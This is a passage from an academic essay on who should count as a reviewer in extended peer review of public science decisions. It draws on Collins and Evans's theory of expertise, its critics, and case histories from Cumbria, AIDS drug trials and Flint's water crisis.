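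Arie Rip, a scholar of technology assessment whom Collins and Evans quote, proposed that outsiders *earn entry by making a specific claim*. He wrote that "participation is not a citizen's right per se, but has to be earned". A new party may upset the balance of forces in a dispute, so he would admit one only when doing so promises to make the positions and the evidence clearer. The furnaceman gets in easily, because he can tell the council which filters the workers bypassed and roughly when. The cleaner again stays out, along with anyone who has noticed something but lacks the time or confidence to turn it into a claim. The pamphleteer may get in, because his claim is specific even though it is false, and a well-funded group could supply a new claim of that kind every week.

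A large advantage of Rip's rule is that the council can check the filter records instead of assessing anybody's character or credentials. If the furnaceman is right, the modellers must change their figures. Once someone has shown the pamphleteer the blood tests, the council can decline to hear the same claim again. Some supporters of post-normal science have started to work on a related problem. In *Extended Peer Communities*, Meisch, Bremer and colleagues explore, in two European projects on climate action, methods for critically appraising tacit knowledge, which people have but find hard to put into words. Such methods might help the furnaceman, who may know from the sound of the fans that the filters are failing.

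Under *random selection* the council would draw twelve names from the electoral roll. A lobby could not easily pack the panel, and nobody would need to prove a stake. But the furnaceman and the chemist live elsewhere, so they could not be chosen. Even if sixty former smelter workers still lived in the town, the chance of drawing any of them would be only about one in forty. Foreign residents who cannot vote would also be excluded, however close to the fence they lived.

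A random panel makes more sense as a jury that hears witnesses. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did something similar in 1976, though Collins and Evans do not say that it drew lots. The city asked twelve residents whether its universities should be allowed to do research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. After hearing supporters and opponents, they recommended allowing the work under conditions much like the national guidelines. Collins and Evans report that the participants widely thought the process a success, but add that people who agree to serve on such a panel are unusual. Such a jury would suit the smelter town quite well, and the council could find witnesses through an open call for specific claims. But somebody would still have to choose which witnesses to hear, so the council would face the same question about who may take part.

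A rule about who may join also cannot make people attend. Rip describes an American conference meant to resolve the dispute over the herbicide 2,4,5-T. Opponents of the herbicide refused to attend a second conference because they felt the first had co-opted them. In the Netherlands and Austria, pro-nuclear groups dominated some energy conferences so heavily that the members of the public they wanted to persuade stayed away.

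### Good citizens and bad populists

Ravetz has admitted that the original framework of post-normal science is inadequate for telling real science done by good citizens from pseudo-science done by bad populists. In *Reflections on ‘informed critical resistance, reform and the making of futures’*, Ravetz (2018) asked, but left open, whether the movement would need to distinguish a good "extended peer community" from a bad "distended peer community".

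Ravetz had met the problem long before. In his 1971 book on the social problems of science, he hoped that a tradition of "critical science", in which researchers expose harms and abuses, would renew scientists' commitment to good work. Krys Markowski, a student at Leeds, asked what would keep quality high in critical science, where people are in conflict from the start, if academic science had relied on an isolated and idealistic community to do so. Ravetz could only suggest that the good critics might fight fair, and he preferred not to base a philosophy on that assumption. He says the book's sequel took him so long because he had to face such problems. When he and Funtowicz arrived at post-normal science, he regarded it as a workaround that at least gave people the concepts to recognize the problem.

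This admission is damaging because Markowski's question applies directly to extended peer review. Funtowicz and Ravetz moved quality control into the very conditions that worried him, and their definition of the community covers both populists and citizens who have a stake.

Ravetz thinks that some cases are easy, such as people who sell expensive false cures for cancer. His hard case is the PACE trial, which tested an activity-based treatment for chronic fatigue syndrome. Its supporters included an eminent psychiatrist and distinguished academic institutions. They said that critics had harassed them, even with death threats, and so were not entitled to see the primary data. But the critics included academics from all the relevant disciplines and respected patients' groups. An organizer who tried to sort these people into good citizens and bad populists would probably get it wrong. It would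 be easier to ask whether the data would help someone check the trial's conclusions. If so, the bad behaviour of some critics is a reason to exclude them, and possibly to call the police, but not to withhold the data from the others.

### What happens if the panel votes

A calculation shows how much membership can matter. Suppose nine specialists vote on whether the smelter model is sound. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and one specialist's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least five of them are. There are 126 ways to choose five people from nine, so the chance that exactly five are right is 126 multiplied by 0.7 five times and by 0.3 four times, or 17.2 per cent. The chances for six, seven, eight and nine are 26.7, 26.7, 15.6 and 4.0 per cent, and the total is about 90 per cent.

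The council could now add twelve laypeople, who are also independent but right only 60 per cent of the time. It could instead add six people who always vote together for the wrong answer, or add both groups.

| Who votes | Correct votes needed | Chance of the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nine specialists | 5 of 9 | 90% |
| Specialists and twelve independent laypeople | 11 of 21 | 91% |
| Specialists and the bloc of six | 8 of 15 | 20% |
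| All three groups | 14 of 27 | 51% |

The laypeople help slightly, although each of them is a worse judge than any specialist. The bloc cuts the panel's chance of being right from 90 per cent to 19.6 per cent, because its six wrong votes mean that at least eight of the nine specialists must be right. Adding the laypeople raises that chance to roughly 50 per cent, and it would take more than sixty of them to restore the original 90 per cent.

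Goodin's argument about voting suggests that people with no interest in a question are harmless, because they will vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that real people also vote from prejudice or trivial interests, and so may all lean the same way. Even random votes don't cancel out exactly. If the twelve laypeople tossed coins, the panel of twenty-one would be right only 79 per cent of the time. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand affected people voting alongside a million unaffected ones. If the million tossed coins, one side would typically lead among them by about a thousand votes, and the affected people would lose about one time in six even if they were unanimous.

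A review should not be a vote. Collins and Evans report that participants in a 2001 European Union workshop on "democratising expertise" said the phrase did not mean majority voting in science. A reviewer, unlike a voter, has to give reasons that other people can check. If the furnaceman is right that the night shift bypassed the filters, the model is wrong about the dust, even if the other eleven members vote for it. In ordinary peer review, too, an editor may reject a paper because of one sound objection from one referee.

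Giving reasons is especially valuable when the specialists' errors are not independent. Suppose all nine rely on the same faulty dust measurements, so they are all right 70 per cent of the time and all wrong otherwise. The twelve laypeople can almost never outvote them, so adding their votes raises the panel's accuracy by less than one percentage point. But a single layperson who notices that the dust gauge is behind a wall could correct all nine by pointing this out.

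The calculation still matters because panels do not always have time to check reasons. If the council needs an answer by Friday, the chair may report that most members found the model sound, and a bloc then has nearly the same effect as in a vote. Journalists and councillors who cannot follow the argument may also go by how many members are on each side. An organizer who worries about this should pay less attention to whether members have degrees than to whether several of them, including the specialists, share an employer, a funder or a source for their figures.

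## The third-wave answer: a boundary set by expertise, not certificates

The council in the smelter town would do better to choose reviewers for what they know than for their stake, but it still needs to decide what counts as knowledge. In 2002, Collins and Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, proposed that only experts should judge the technical part of a public decision. They defined an expert as anyone with real specialist skill in the matter, whether or not a university has certified it. They dislike the phrase "lay expertise", since a layman is by definition not an expert. They prefer to speak of *experience-based experts*, such as the retired furnaceman, and insist that such people are found in small specialist groups, not throughout the population.

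### Three waves and two problems

Collins and Evans sort the social study of science into three "waves", a division they admit is a caricature. In the first wave, during the 1950s and 1960s, most scholars tried to explain the success of science and did not question its authority. They thought a good scientific training entitled someone to speak decisively on her own field, and often on other people's. The second wave began in the early 1970s, after Kuhn. Its sociologists, including Collins, used methodological relativism to show that experiments and theories are never quite enough to end a scientific dispute.

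This work weakened the old reason for leaving public decisions to certified scientists. If scientists have no special access to the truth, the public may well refuse to accept decisions that scientists make in private. Collins and Evans call this the *problem of legitimacy*, and they credit the second wave with solving it by showing that people outside the laboratory have something to contribute. But the solution created the *problem of extension*, which is how far participation should extend beyond certified scientists. Sociologists had come to treat "expert" as only a label, so they had no basis for setting a limit.

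Collins and Evans conceded that legitimacy was still the more pressing problem in practical politics, but they thought extension might become pressing later. They knew of cases in which the public had been wrong. In one, American scientific advisers concluded that AD-X2, a battery additive launched in the mid-1940s, had no significant effect. Its users lobbied so hard that the director of the National Bureau of Standards lost his job. Protests from scientists got him reinstated, but the additive stayed on sale until the mid-1960s.

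The third wave would add to the second without replacing it. Collins and Evans keep methodological relativism for explaining how scientists come to agree, but they also ask how to make decisions before scientists agree. To answer this, they treat expertise as something real that people have or lack. Collins described the need for this in an essay that the website AIDSTruth reposted. Social scientists, he wrote, are "nowadays unbeatable" at showing that there is another side to a story, but that does not tell anyone what to do.

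### Choosing experts before the result is known

Referees of the 2002 paper doubted that anyone could build a rule on expertise. They thought people could tell who the experts in a dispute were "only after the dust has settled", when everyone knows whose claims prevailed. Collins and Evans call this the *expert's regress*, after the "experimenter's regress", in which scientists can tell only with hindsight which attempts to repeat an experiment succeeded.

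Collins and Evans first reply that politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so ministers have to pick experts while a dispute is still open, as they already do continually. This shows only that someone must choose, which would be just as true if they chose by lottery. A better reply is that being an expert is different from being right. An organizer cannot know today whether a soil chemist's verdict on the smelter will prove correct, but she can find out whether the chemist has ever measured lead in soil. In a 2019 restatement, Collins and Evans say that it can take half a century or more to learn which decision was right, whereas people can identify the best experts in the short term and make the best decision on their advice. The best decision in this sense can still be wrong, for example if all nine specialists relied on the same faulty dust gauge.

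### Kinds of expertise

Collins and Evans start with sociologists like themselves. A sociologist who sets out to study physicists usually has no expertise in physics. With enough effort she may acquire *interactional expertise*, which is enough command of a field's language to discuss it competently with its practitioners. She seldom acquires *contributory expertise*, the skill to do the field's work and add to it. Collins tried to acquire interactional expertise in the physics of amorphous semiconductors and failed completely. He did better with paranormal spoon-bending, and co-wrote a paper on how to investigate it that *Nature* published in 1975.

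These experiences are a good argument that expertise is more than a label. If it were only a label, Collins would not have needed to study semiconductors, and it is hard to see what he could have failed at. But the experiences do not show where competence begins, and Collins and Evans admit that the boundaries between their categories are blurred. Some hostile scientists say that sociologists of science never get past the "no expertise" stage.

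An expert must have a skill that a newcomer could not imitate well enough to pass among the people who have it. Long experience alone is not enough. Most people have decades of experience of lying in bed in the morning, but nobody is an expert at it, because anyone could do it without practice.

Interactional expertise matters because two groups with different skills can combine them only if someone understands both. After the Chernobyl accident, government scientists were reluctant to learn from Cumbrian sheep farmers, who knew things about the hills that the scientists did not. Collins and Evans argue that only one group needs to understand the other's language, and that this group is then responsible for combining what both know. If the scientists will not learn from the farmers, the farmers need a translator. For the furnaceman, this might be an engineer who can turn his memories of the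 night shift into an estimate of how many hours the filters were out of use. An organizer can easily follow this advice, and it may help the furnaceman more than a seat on the panel would.

In *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, Collins later added two scales, one for how much contact a person has had with a field's tacit knowledge and one for how esoteric the field is. A reviewer might therefore be a master of something nearly everybody can do, or a beginner at something only fifty people in the world can do.

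Skill in one field can also help with another. Collins and Evans call this *referred expertise*, by analogy with referred pain, as when a back injury causes pain in the leg. The managers of a large gravitational-wave project had come from high-energy physics. Some of the project's scientists thought that field was too distant to be much help, and one complained that after two years the project manager still did not really know what detecting gravitational waves involved. Collins and Evans think such managers nevertheless do better than people who have never worked in science, because they know from experience what it takes to contribute to a science. Collins and Evans also mention the awkward case of General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project although he was not a physicist.

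Citizens with none of these skills can still judge whom to believe, an ability that Collins and Evans call *discrimination*. They can ask whether someone has made unreliable claims before, contradicts himself, or stands to gain. The main example is cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear fusion in simple apparatus near room temperature. Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the field, knew far more about it than any newspaper reader and went on believing in it. Newspaper readers had heard that scientists had tested cold fusion and rejected it, and Collins and Evans think these readers judged well. But discrimination is then only as good as what people read and hear. If a lobby persuades broadcasters that a settled question is open, sensible citizens who use the same method will get the wrong answer.

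### Scientists on the wrong side of the line

The *core-set* in a scientific dispute is the small group of specialists, perhaps only a dozen, whose experiments or theoretical work bear directly on it. They have no extra formal qualifications, but differ from other scientists in their experience and in belonging to a group that shares it. Collins and Evans base their boundary on this observation. If experience makes the difference among scientists, an organizer has no good reason to select people by degree instead of experience.

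The boundary therefore separates specialists in the question from everyone else, including most scientists. Collins and Evans say that scientists, as scientists, have "nothing special to offer" on public questions outside their own specialisms. A distinguished astronomer has the same standing on the smelter as a bus driver. A petition signed by a thousand scientists deserves only the weight of the signatories who work on the question.

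Collins had an earlier reason for distrusting scientists outside the specialty in dispute. Specialists become certain slowly because they hear every counter-argument. Other scientists often become certain sooner because they learn about the dispute from colleagues, journals and the press, all of which simplify it. Collins and Evans describe a "feeding-frenzy" in which scientists outside the core-set rejected cold fusion. This is hard to reconcile with their praise for newspaper readers who rejected it on less evidence. Presumably they fault the scientists for speaking as experts on cold fusion, not for disbelieving in it.

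A specialism also has no clear boundary. A Physics World review of Collins and Evans's later book says that scientists are the best qualified to comment on technical matters "close to their own specialisms". For a soil chemist who has studied cadmium but never lead, a question about lead is surely close. Her referred expertise should count for something, but Collins and Evans leave open how much.

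Sometimes the boundary implies that fewer people should judge. In July 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a high-speed train into a nuclear fuel flask to show that the flask could carry spent fuel safely. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said on television that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. That December, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration crashed an airliner full of dummies to test a kerosene meant to reduce fires. The aircraft burned, and newspapers called the kerosene a failure.

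Specialists interpreted both tests differently from the viewers. The flask's wagon had no wheels, and wheels might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. There were also no rails beyond the point of impact, where they might have pierced the flask. In the American test, a steel pylon had entered an engine, the fire was less severe than it looked, and some passengers could have escaped. Collins and Evans conclude that only certified experts, including those from environmental and safety groups, should have judged the tests. The tests are good evidence that the viewers needed specialists, but weaker evidence for excluding the viewers. The viewers mostly lacked facts, and anyone can see why missing rails matter once somebody has pointed them out.

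Scientists sometimes welcome experts without certificates. Stage magicians helped investigate Jacques Benveniste's claim that water keeps a memory of substances no longer in it. Magicians are experts in deception, so Collins and Evans can see this as a reasonable extension of the core-set. They also suggest a less flattering explanation, that scientists wanted to reject the claim quickly and publicly without the long work of showing that water has no such memory.

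### What is the case and what to do

Collins and Evans divide a public decision into a *technical phase*, about what is the case, and a *political phase*, about what to do. People take part in the technical phase because of their expertise and in the political phase because of their rights. To separate expertise from rights, they imagine that London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have had the stake in the farms, but the farmers would still have had the knowledge.

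A financier could also send a solicitor to represent his interests, or state them in a survey, but Collins and Evans say that nobody can send a proxy to exercise a skill, because an expert has to respond to whatever comes up. This fits awkwardly with their advice that farmers might speak through a translator, which works only if the translator keeps going back to the farmers with new questions.

Critics of such a division can point out that politics influences technical work too. The historian Steven Shapin found that what people studying the brain observed in nineteenth-century Edinburgh corresponded to their positions in local politics. Collins and Evans accept this finding but answer that it would still have been absurd to consult Edinburgh's politicians about the structure of the brain. Similarly, evidence that politics affects judges is a reason to protect courts from politics rather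 than to let politicians decide verdicts.

Collins and Evans expect the political decision to come before the scientific one, because scientists usually agree too late to help. They therefore want the technical and political phases to run side by side, with the political phase taking priority at first. They object that Funtowicz and Ravetz's extended peer review merges the phases and treats different kinds of knowledge as interchangeable.

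The phases are harder to separate when nearly everyone has relevant experience. Drivers know things about cars that designers need to know, and they also have political views about fuel taxes and pollution. Collins and Evans admit that a driver's rights as a user and as a citizen are very hard to separate.

Collins and Evans are more confident about planning. Local people know exactly how a new quarry will damage the area, but they may know nothing about its benefits to the wider region. Their expertise alone therefore tends to count against the quarry. A homeowner also has an interest in opposing it, because it may lower the value of her house. A labourer who hopes to work there has the same local knowledge but an interest in supporting it. Collins and Evans take this as a sign that the distinction between expertise and interests is useful even where it is difficult to apply.

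### Four kinds of science

Collins and Evans argue that how much the public should contribute depends on whether the specialists are likely to agree and on what must happen before they do. They distinguish four kinds of science where the public's experience is not already part of the subject.

| Kind of science | Will the specialists agree? | Example | The public's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | They already do | Routine procedures, until a court case reopens them | Little, since specialists can act as consultants |
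| Golem | Probably, though it may take decades | Whether "mad cow" disease causes a fatal brain disease in people | Helping to decide what to do in the meantime |
| Historical | Not in the foreseeable future | Ecological effects of genetically modified crops | A lasting part in deciding what to do |
| Reflexive historical | Not in the foreseeable future, partly because people's choices alter the result | Global warming | A lasting part in deciding, and in making the policy work |

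"Golem" science is named after the powerful but clumsy creature of Jewish legend. Collins and Evans see no reason for the public to help settle whether mad cow disease infects people, unless some people outside the laboratories have relevant expertise. They say the public's complaint was often that politicians had tried to close the question early to reassure everyone. As the specialists approach agreement, the public's share in the decision should slowly shrink.

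In reflexive historical science, by contrast, the technical phase itself needs more kinds of experts. Anyone who forecasts the climate of 2090 must make assumptions about what governments will do, so people who study politics and regulation belong among the specialists. Taking part in this phase still requires expertise, and a voter's opinion about what governments ought to do belongs in the political phase.

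Collins and Evans say that the three unsettled kinds of science cover what Funtowicz and Ravetz call post-normal science. Collins and Evans's version handles Yearley's example of cosmology better. Cosmologists may be very uncertain about the early universe, but nobody has to decide what to do about it in the meantime, so the public has no special part to play. Collins and Evans also separate uncertainty that research will probably remove from uncertainty that will remain, which Funtowicz and Ravetz's 1993 diagram does not.

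But an organizer has to guess at the start whether the specialists will ever agree, and Collins and Evans themselves guessed partly wrong. They listed global warming among the questions on which nobody should expect agreement in the foreseeable future. Climate scientists have since agreed that human activity is warming the planet, although they still disagree about how severe some of the effects will be. A single field evidently contains questions of several kinds. Yearley's point that people can dispute the classification therefore applies here too, and a lobby gains if it can get a settled question classed as unsettled.

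### Which fields count

An organizer has to decide which fields bear on her question before she can look for experts in them. Collins and Evans treat this as a separate choice, and admit that they have "almost nothing to say" about it. On skill alone, an experienced astrologer is as much an expert as a soil chemist, because she has mastered an esoteric skill that a newcomer could not fake among other astrologers.

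Collins and Evans exclude her by requiring *continuity*. A field counts if its practitioners' expertise is continuous with that of the core-set, so that they could reasonably claim to belong to it. Unlike astrology, knowledge of grazing sheep is continuous with the ecology of radiation. Collins and Evans relate this to the philosopher Stephen Turner's distinction between experts whose authority nearly everyone accepts, such as physicists, and experts whom only a body of adherents accepts, such as theologians. They largely confine themselves to expertise like the physicists', and call the justification for this limit an unresolved problem.

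Continuity is easy to see in the furnaceman's case, since he and the modellers are both concerned with how much dust leaves the chimney. It is harder to judge for a homeopath who has treated the town's lead workers for thirty years, keeps careful records, and has read the toxicology. Collins and Evans would probably say that her networks of colleagues and ideas do not overlap with those of mainstream scientists, which is how they explain what happened to cold fusion. But mainstream scientists have a large say in whom they talk to, so this test gives them some control over who may criticize them. They may have had excellent reasons for ending the conversation, but the lack of overlap does not show whether they did.

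Collins and Evans openly state that the test rests on a preference for the scientific way of life. Yearley, who refereed their paper, asked whether they would also let only people with the right training and enough gallery visits judge the merits of Tracey Emin's unmade bed, which the Tate Gallery had exhibited as art. They replied that people make art for others to experience, so its audience may have a say that the audience for physics does not. They offer no deeper proof that specialists should judge science. They write that "this is the kind of society we like", and say in a note that the whole paper depends on agreement to play by the rules of Western science. Collins later developed the idea as "elective modernism", which treats scientific values as aspirations that a society can choose, without claiming that any strict rule separates science from everything else.

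A determined relativist could answer that she prefers a different kind of society. This matters less to an organizer than it might seem, because even the climate sceptics Pearce described appealed to scientific values. A more common difficulty is the toxicologist paid by the smelter company, who may have contributory expertise and a place in the core-set.

Collins and Evans give the council grounds for complaint if the toxicologist slants his findings. They point out that academics who think science is entirely political would have to treat a tobacco company's account of the evidence as merely its point of view. On the third-wave view, the company has done something scientifically wrong. This is a reason to examine the toxicologist's work closely, but Collins and Evans provide no rule that would keep him off the panel.

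### Who chooses the question

Collins and Evans had meant their paper as a small addition to their field, and the amount of opposition surprised them. In June 2003, *Social Studies of Science* published several replies. *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (Jasanoff, 2003) was about who frames the question that experts answer. In the smelter town, the consultants may be competent to say whether the dust will stay below the legal limit, but a resident may want to know why the town should depend on lead at all.

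Brian Wynne, whose sheep-farmer study Collins and Evans had reinterpreted, made a similar case in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003). He returned to it in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), partly because he thought critics had misunderstood him. He says there that he never claimed the public knows more than scientists about specialist questions. He claims that every citizen is qualified to help decide what a public issue is about, which is not a specialist question. If officials define nuclear power as an issue of safety alone, they will tend to conclude that anyone who still objects has misunderstood the safety research. Wynne thinks this revives the "deficit model", which explains public opposition to a technology by public ignorance.

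Collins and Evans (2003), in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*, responded to the critics in the same issue. Their 2002 paper had already answered them on framing: one reason not to leave the decision to specialists is that the questions they were given may not match the public's concerns. On this account, citizens can raise their questions in the political phase and experts can answer the technical ones, and the two sides agree when the position is stated this simply.

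Wynne objects that the political choices cannot all be separated from the technical work, because some of them are part of it. In *Strife of Brian*, an interview with Antonsen and Nilsen (2013), he gave the example of the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses the environmental risks of genetically modified crops by comparing them with ordinary intensive farming. A crop may do no more harm than intensive farming but considerably more than a gentler method. Even if every panel member were a first-rate ecologist and every measurement were correct, the verdict would still depend on the choice of comparison, which no measurement can settle.

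Wynne also criticizes the authority for treating the European Union as a single environment, although soils, climates and farming methods vary from Finland to Greece. He believes it does this because the European Commission wants a single market. A draft law of 2011 would have let a country refuse to grow an approved crop, but only on non-scientific grounds. A government that believed its own environment made the crop riskier could not have given that as its reason. Officials thus used the boundary between science and politics to exclude a scientific objection.

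This is a serious problem for Collins and Evans, who can say who belongs in the technical phase but have no procedure for noticing a political choice already in it. Wynne's remedy, however, is close to their scheme. If he chaired such a panel, he would identify the value judgments in its work and make politicians take public responsibility for them. He too wants to separate the choices from the findings, but he expects the panel to have to do this each time.

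Finding the hidden choices may also take expertise. In the early 1980s, Wynne worked at an international research institute in Austria that had published a large computer study of the world's energy. According to the study, the world needed to build a nuclear power station every two days for fifty years. Wynne and Bill Keepin, who had worked in the institute's energy group, found that the elaborate model added nothing. The results followed so directly from the assumptions that anyone could have worked them out on a pocket calculator. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who had supported the study, sent their paper to colleagues and could find nothing wrong with it. Keepin had inside knowledge of the model, and Wynne had a doctorate in materials science. Citizens without such expertise can ask why a study favours nuclear power, but they would have struggled to show that the model added nothing.

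Arie Rip thought that outsiders should earn their place with specific claims, but he objected to the third wave's use of core-sets as a starting point. In *Constructing Expertise*, Rip (2003) asked how esoteric sciences take shape and who protects them while they grow. In practice, there may be a dozen specialists in modelling dust from chimneys, because companies have paid for such models for decades, and none in what happens to children who eat vegetables grown in the dust. A council of existing experts would then hear a lot about modelling the dust and little about its effects on those children.

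Collins and Evans had acknowledged in 2002 that they could have started elsewhere, and said they began with esoteric science because they knew it well. This is a fair defence of their method, and Rip's point does not make the dust modellers less expert about dust. But his point does mean that a council should not assume a danger is small just because few people specialise in it.

The 2002 paper also said little about institutions or who should have power. Collins, Weinel and Evans conceded this in *Politics of the Third Wave and Elective Modernism*, where they blamed the hostile reception partly on a "political vacuum" in the paper and partly on confusing terminology. They now recommended asking and answering as many technical questions as is reasonable, and publicising the answers as widely as possible, before making "what is always a political decision". This should reassure anyone who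 feared that the third wave would put experts in charge. It answers Wynne's objection less well, because somebody still has to decide which technical questions are reasonable.

### What is left of the membership problem

Of its six candidates, the council should now admit the furnaceman and the soil chemist as experts, along with the grandmother if the panel is considering how children come into contact with soil. The landlord can argue for his forty houses in the political phase. The pamphleteer is a harder case because he may have read enough toxicology to talk like a toxicologist. If so, the council would be excluding him more because his claims are no longer continuous with the science than because he lacks skill.

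The cleaner fares worst under this boundary, because wiping a windowsill takes no more specialist skill than lying in bed. She is therefore not an expert, even though the dust she wipes up could show that the model is wrong. Collins and Evans's boundary makes most sense as a rule about who should weigh the evidence. Funtowicz and Ravetz's idea of extended facts is still useful for collecting evidence, and at that stage the council can hear from almost anyone. Sampling the windowsill would cost very little, and the chemist can test the dust whatever the cleaner's qualifications.

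How much of the membership problem remains depends on the question. If the council asks how much lead will settle in gardens within a mile of the chimney, few people will dispute which fields are relevant, and Collins and Evans's categories will help it choose among the candidates. If it asks whether the expansion would be good for the town, almost every field and most people's experiences are relevant, so a boundary around expertise excludes hardly anyone. The third wave therefore answers the membership objection fairly well for questions that someone has already made precise. But it gives more power to whoever makes them precise, and deciding who that should be reopens the old dispute about who is affected.

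The dispute is easier to manage at this stage, because objecting to a question takes much less time and training than reviewing an answer. The council could publish its draft questions and accept objections from anyone for a month before looking for experts. After the experts finished their report, the council could ask the objectors whether the experts had answered the agreed questions or quietly replaced them with easier ones.

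## Case histories in which outsiders improved the science

The furnaceman and the cleaner are fictional, but sociologists have studied real people in similar positions. Advocates of wider participation in science often cite hill farmers in Cumbria after the Chernobyl accident, British farm workers who sprayed a herbicide, American AIDS activists, and the residents of Flint, Michigan. In each case, people without scientific credentials knew something that the responsible experts had missed. The cases differ widely in how much difference the outsiders made and how much they needed scientists' support.

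### Sheep on the Cumbrian fells

In early May 1986, heavy rain brought radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. On 20 June the government banned farmers in the affected area from moving or slaughtering their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, because they thought the caesium in the lambs would soon decline. Instead they extended it indefinitely, and the last restrictions ended in 2012.

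The forecast failed because the scientists had relied on what they knew about clay soils, which bind caesium so that grass takes up little of it. In the peaty soils of the fells, caesium remains available to the grass, so the sheep went on eating it.

Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, described other mistakes they could have prevented. To test whether the mineral bentonite would bind the caesium, scientists spread it on fenced plots and grazed sheep there. The farmers said that fell sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but the farmers knew that this grass was scarce and that they would need it later in the year.

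Wynne was most interested in why the farmers stopped believing the scientists. The farmers lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and suspected that some of the contamination was older than Chernobyl. Officials at first blamed Chernobyl, but later conceded that only about half of the caesium came from there. Wynne thought the farmers had sensibly judged an institution they had dealt with for decades. People without farming knowledge can also make this kind of judgment.

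Collins and Evans treat the same events as a failure of communication between two groups of specialists. They say the farmers were experts without certificates, rather than laypeople. The farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep on mildly radioactive grassland, and in some respects knew more than the ministry's scientists. On this view, the Cumbrian case supports consulting a few hundred sheep farmers, but not the public at large.

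This seems right about the pens, but it exaggerates what the farmers knew. A sheep that has eaten a little caesium looks like any other sheep, so decades of farming near Sellafield would have taught them little about how caesium moves through soil and grass. The most serious mistake was the three-week forecast, which they could not have corrected without a soil chemist. Wynne's reading better explains why the farmers also doubted advice that had nothing to do with sheep. Collins and Evans partly accept this, crediting the farmers with a local kind of discrimination learned from long experience of the Sellafield authorities.

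The evidence comes mostly from the farmers' side. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, complain that, as far as they can see, Wynne reported no interviews with the ministry's scientists. Some of those scientists stayed on farms for several days, and Wynne recorded what the farmers learned from the visits but not what the scientists learned. The farmers were still right about the pens, but the scientists may have learned more from them than the well-known account suggests.

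### Farm workers and 2,4,5-T

The British dispute over the herbicide 2,4,5-T peaked in 1980, when the farm workers' union campaigned for a ban. Alan Irwin, the sociologist who made the case well known, explained why workers could not take the precautions that the government's Advisory Committee on Pesticides had assumed. Protective clothing was often missing or unbearable in hot weather, the wind changed, and workers could not easily stop when their employer wanted the field finished.

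The committee reviewed the evidence again but did not change its verdict. The case is therefore good evidence that the workers knew something relevant, but it does little to show that experts will use such knowledge once they hear it.

The union also collected cases of miscarriage and birth defects that families blamed on the herbicide, but its members had no special advantage in judging the cause. A worker can see whether there are gloves in the shed, but not whether the spray caused a miscarriage, because miscarriages are also common among people who were never exposed. Finding out requires comparing the rates among exposed and unexposed families. Parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism had the same difficulty. The union also argued that the government should ban a chemical on the balance of probabilities, without waiting for firmer proof. Any citizen may have a view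 on that, because it is a question of how much risk to accept.

An organizer who asked only whether farm workers were experts would have had to accept or reject all their claims together. Rip's rule admits people based on specific claims, so the committee could have accepted the workers' account of spraying and referred the question of miscarriages to an epidemiologist.

### AIDS activists and drug trials

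In 1986, researchers gave some AIDS patients the drug AZT and others a placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors who got which. They stopped the trial early, after nineteen patients on the placebo and one on AZT had died, and the American government approved the drug in March 1987. ACT UP, the best-known AIDS activist group, formed in New York the same month. Activists objected to giving placebos to dying people in further trials, and to rules that excluded patients who took other medicines, including ones that prevented a deadly pneumonia.

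Steven Epstein, the sociologist who documented the campaign, found that activists knew how patients behaved in trials. The researchers had assumed that patients would follow the instructions, but people with a fatal disease had little reason to do so. Some paid chemists to find out whether their capsules contained the drug. Others shared pills with fellow patients or secretly took other treatments. A trial that looked rigorous on paper might therefore compare two groups who were both taking a mix of treatments.

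AIDS activists learned enough medicine and statistics to propose other trial designs, and they found allies among researchers who already thought the trials too restrictive. By 1990 activists were joining the committees of the government's AIDS trial network. Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients and to let them take other medicines.

Collins and colleagues disagree with Epstein about why the researchers gave in to the activists. They say Epstein thinks political pressure was crucial. They accept that pressure may have made researchers look at the activists' claims, but doubt that the activists would have changed the trials without enough technical knowledge to offer workable alternatives. One campaign cannot settle this, because the activists protested and studied at the same time.

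Collins and colleagues call the result a "full cultural merger" between scientists and outsiders, and think it is rarely possible. The leading activists were well educated and gave years to the work, time that a farmer in the lambing season does not have. Epstein also noticed that as some activists became fluent in the science, they grew apart from those who had not learned it, who could no longer be sure that the fluent activists spoke for them.

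### Flint's water

On 25 April 2014, managers appointed by the state of Michigan switched the water supply of Flint, a city of about 100,000 people, from Lake Huron to the Flint River. They hoped to save about five million dollars while a new pipeline was being built. Nobody added the corrosion control that federal rules required. The river water corroded the pipes, releasing lead and using up the chlorine that should have killed bacteria.

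Flint residents complained of discoloured water, rashes and hair loss. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *Citizen Scientists and the Lessons of Flint* reports that they noticed the trouble long before anyone else and called on a few professionals to help document it. One resident, LeeAnne Walters, whose children had raised lead in their blood, taught herself about lead in water and worked with Miguel Del Toral, a specialist at the federal Environmental Protection Agency. Together they established that the city was using no corrosion control. Del Toral wrote a memo about the danger in June 2015, and in August residents learned that state officials intended to ignore it.

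The residents then joined Marc Edwards, a professor of civil engineering at Virginia Tech, in testing the water. They sampled water from 269 homes with great care because they expected officials to question their motives. The official tests had used methods that made lead harder to detect. The residents' results and a local doctors' study of lead in children's blood led the state to issue a health warning and return the city to Lake Huron water in October 2015. President Obama declared a federal emergency the following January.

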